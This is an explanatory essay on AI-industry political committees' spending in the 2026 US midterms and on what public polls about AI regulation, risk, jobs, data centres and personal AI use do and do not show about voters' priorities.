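Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied a cryptocurrency committee's methods of building a very large fund, spending it against candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and helping allies in both parties. HR NEWS (2026) reports in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million. The network also has a nonprofit arm, which can run adverts about issues without naming its donors.

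The largest named donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Supporters of tougher rules also had committees and wealthy donors. By the time Common Dreams published *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026), committees with ties to OpenAI or Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on 2026 races.

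The two biggest AI networks put $50.7 million into the primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis cited by HR NEWS. The Intercept says the committees held back once they saw how unpopular data centres and AI had become. They may also have preferred primaries because fewer people vote in them, so the same money can have more effect.

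HR NEWS reports that the industry's spending defeated one of its targets, but that candidate might have lost anyway. A committee's overall record is no more reliable as evidence, because it can choose to support candidates who are already likely to win. A fairer estimate of the spending's effect would compare similar candidates in similar districts where only one faced the adverts.

Money can also influence politicians without changing how people vote. A legislator who sees a million-dollar campaign against a colleague may quietly drop a bill, and that effect would not show up in election results.

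### When pollsters ask about candidates

Some pollsters ask directly whether a candidate's position on AI matters. In September 2026, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). In the poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio that Common Dreams reports, roughly three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from AI companies' committees.

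These answers show which candidate an issue makes people favor, but not how much the issue matters to them. Someone can prefer a candidate who supports guardrails and still vote for the opponent because of taxes. The question about money also identifies the donors, but many voters never find out who they are. Guardrails Action, which co-sponsored the second poll, advocates for strong AI rules and tells candidates to avoid the industry's money.

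Demand Progress has a similar interest, since it campaigns against federal attempts to block state AI laws and uses polls in that campaign. In one press release, it reported that 70% of Democratic voters and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to fight such an attempt. In the headline, it urged two of those leaders, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, to do so, saying that voters wanted it.

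Soon after the midterms, from 13 to 17 November 2026, Demand Progress surveyed 1,000 voters through YouGov Blue, the part of YouGov that works for Democratic and progressive clients. A sample of that size has a margin of error of at least 3.1 points, and the order and wording of the questions could easily shift the results by more than that. In its November 2025 questionnaire, for example, Demand Progress first asked whether people trusted technology companies to give safety enough priority, and then asked what worried them about regulating AI. People who have just said they distrust the companies may be more willing to favour regulation.

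A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has an interest in the result. Quinnipiac, which has no campaign to promote, also found a large majority for stricter guardrails, so the evidence for this general preference doesn't depend on advocacy polls. But asking voters about AI after the midterms isn't enough to show that the issue changed their votes, because people often can't tell which of many reasons decided their vote.

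### Different worries call for different rules

A politician who hears that voters are worried about AI could respond with very different laws, many of which would have no effect on how carefully companies develop it:

| Worry | Rules it supports | Likely effect on competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | Safety tests, outside audits, limits on capability | Binds all of them to spend more on alignment |
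| Hacking | Security tests and safeguards against misuse | Binds all of them, but could miss accidents before release |
| Job losses | Retraining, notice of layoffs, taxes on companies that replace workers | Little |
| Electricity, water and noise | Limits on data centres, or higher charges for power | Makes computing scarcer or more expensive |
| Harm to children | Age checks and limits on chatbots for minors | Little |

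Fewer people worry about extreme risks than about practical ones. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Thirty-three percent saw a high risk of human extinction (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans).

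That third is a large share for such a terrible outcome, but the wording matters a lot. In the three-state poll by Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, 60 to 65% agreed that AI could *eventually* pose a risk to humanity's survival. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could agree without calling the risk high.

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that the share of workers who fear technology could make their own jobs obsolete rose by seven points in a year to 27%. The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters* described a poll of 2,511 working-class voters in which at least 80% wanted retraining and education programmes for people who lose jobs to AI. The poll's sponsor, Working Families Power, campaigns for such policies. These programmes would not give AI developers more reason to test their models.

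Concern about AI's effect on the environment has also grown. In an AP-NORC poll, 53% of respondents were extremely or very concerned, up from 41% a year earlier (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

If enough places limit data centres, computing will probably become more expensive. In Jensen and colleagues' model, more expensive computing makes AI safer only if the alignment tax is large enough, and otherwise makes it more dangerous. Voters who limit data centres to protect their water supply may therefore succeed without making AI safer.

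Parents may have another priority. An age check could satisfy a father who worries about what a chatbot tells his daughter, even if the company keeps building more powerful models as fast as before. Politicians can therefore meet a popular demand for AI rules without slowing the race between developers, and many have reason to, since companies would resist a limit on development much more strongly than an age check.

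### Using AI while wanting rules for it

Young adults' answers to polls suggest that people can benefit from AI and still worry about it, though sceptics sometimes argue that people who keep using AI can't be very worried. In January 2026, 45% of voters under 30 said AI had helped them personally and 28% said it had harmed them, compared with 26% and 20% of all voters, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). In the October poll, 65% of Americans under 30 said AI was bad for society, more than in any older group.

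The two opinions are compatible because they concern different people. Overall, 57% called AI bad for society and 50% called it good for them personally, so at least

57 + 50 − 100 = 7%

must have given both answers, and the true share may be much higher. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* describes a similar gap in April. Voters thought AI hurt job creation in the United States by 56% to 21%, but they were nearly evenly divided about its effect on their own lives, with 30% saying it hurt and 26% saying it helped.

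A student who uses a chatbot to revise for an exam gets the whole benefit, while most of any wider harm falls on other people. She may still want AI regulated, just as a driver may want strict rules on exhaust fumes. If she gave up the chatbot, she would lose its help with little effect on the company, so quitting alone would achieve less than a rule. A careful developer faces the same problem when it considers slowing down alone.

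Some use isn't a free choice either. Employers can require it, and companies add AI to search engines and phones that people already had.

People's use of AI suggests that many of them find today's products worth having, and they would probably resist a rule that took those away. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would accept a delay to a more powerful model they have never tried. A direct test would be to have AI users and non-users choose between no rule and a rule that delayed the next model or raised its price, and then compare the two groups' answers.
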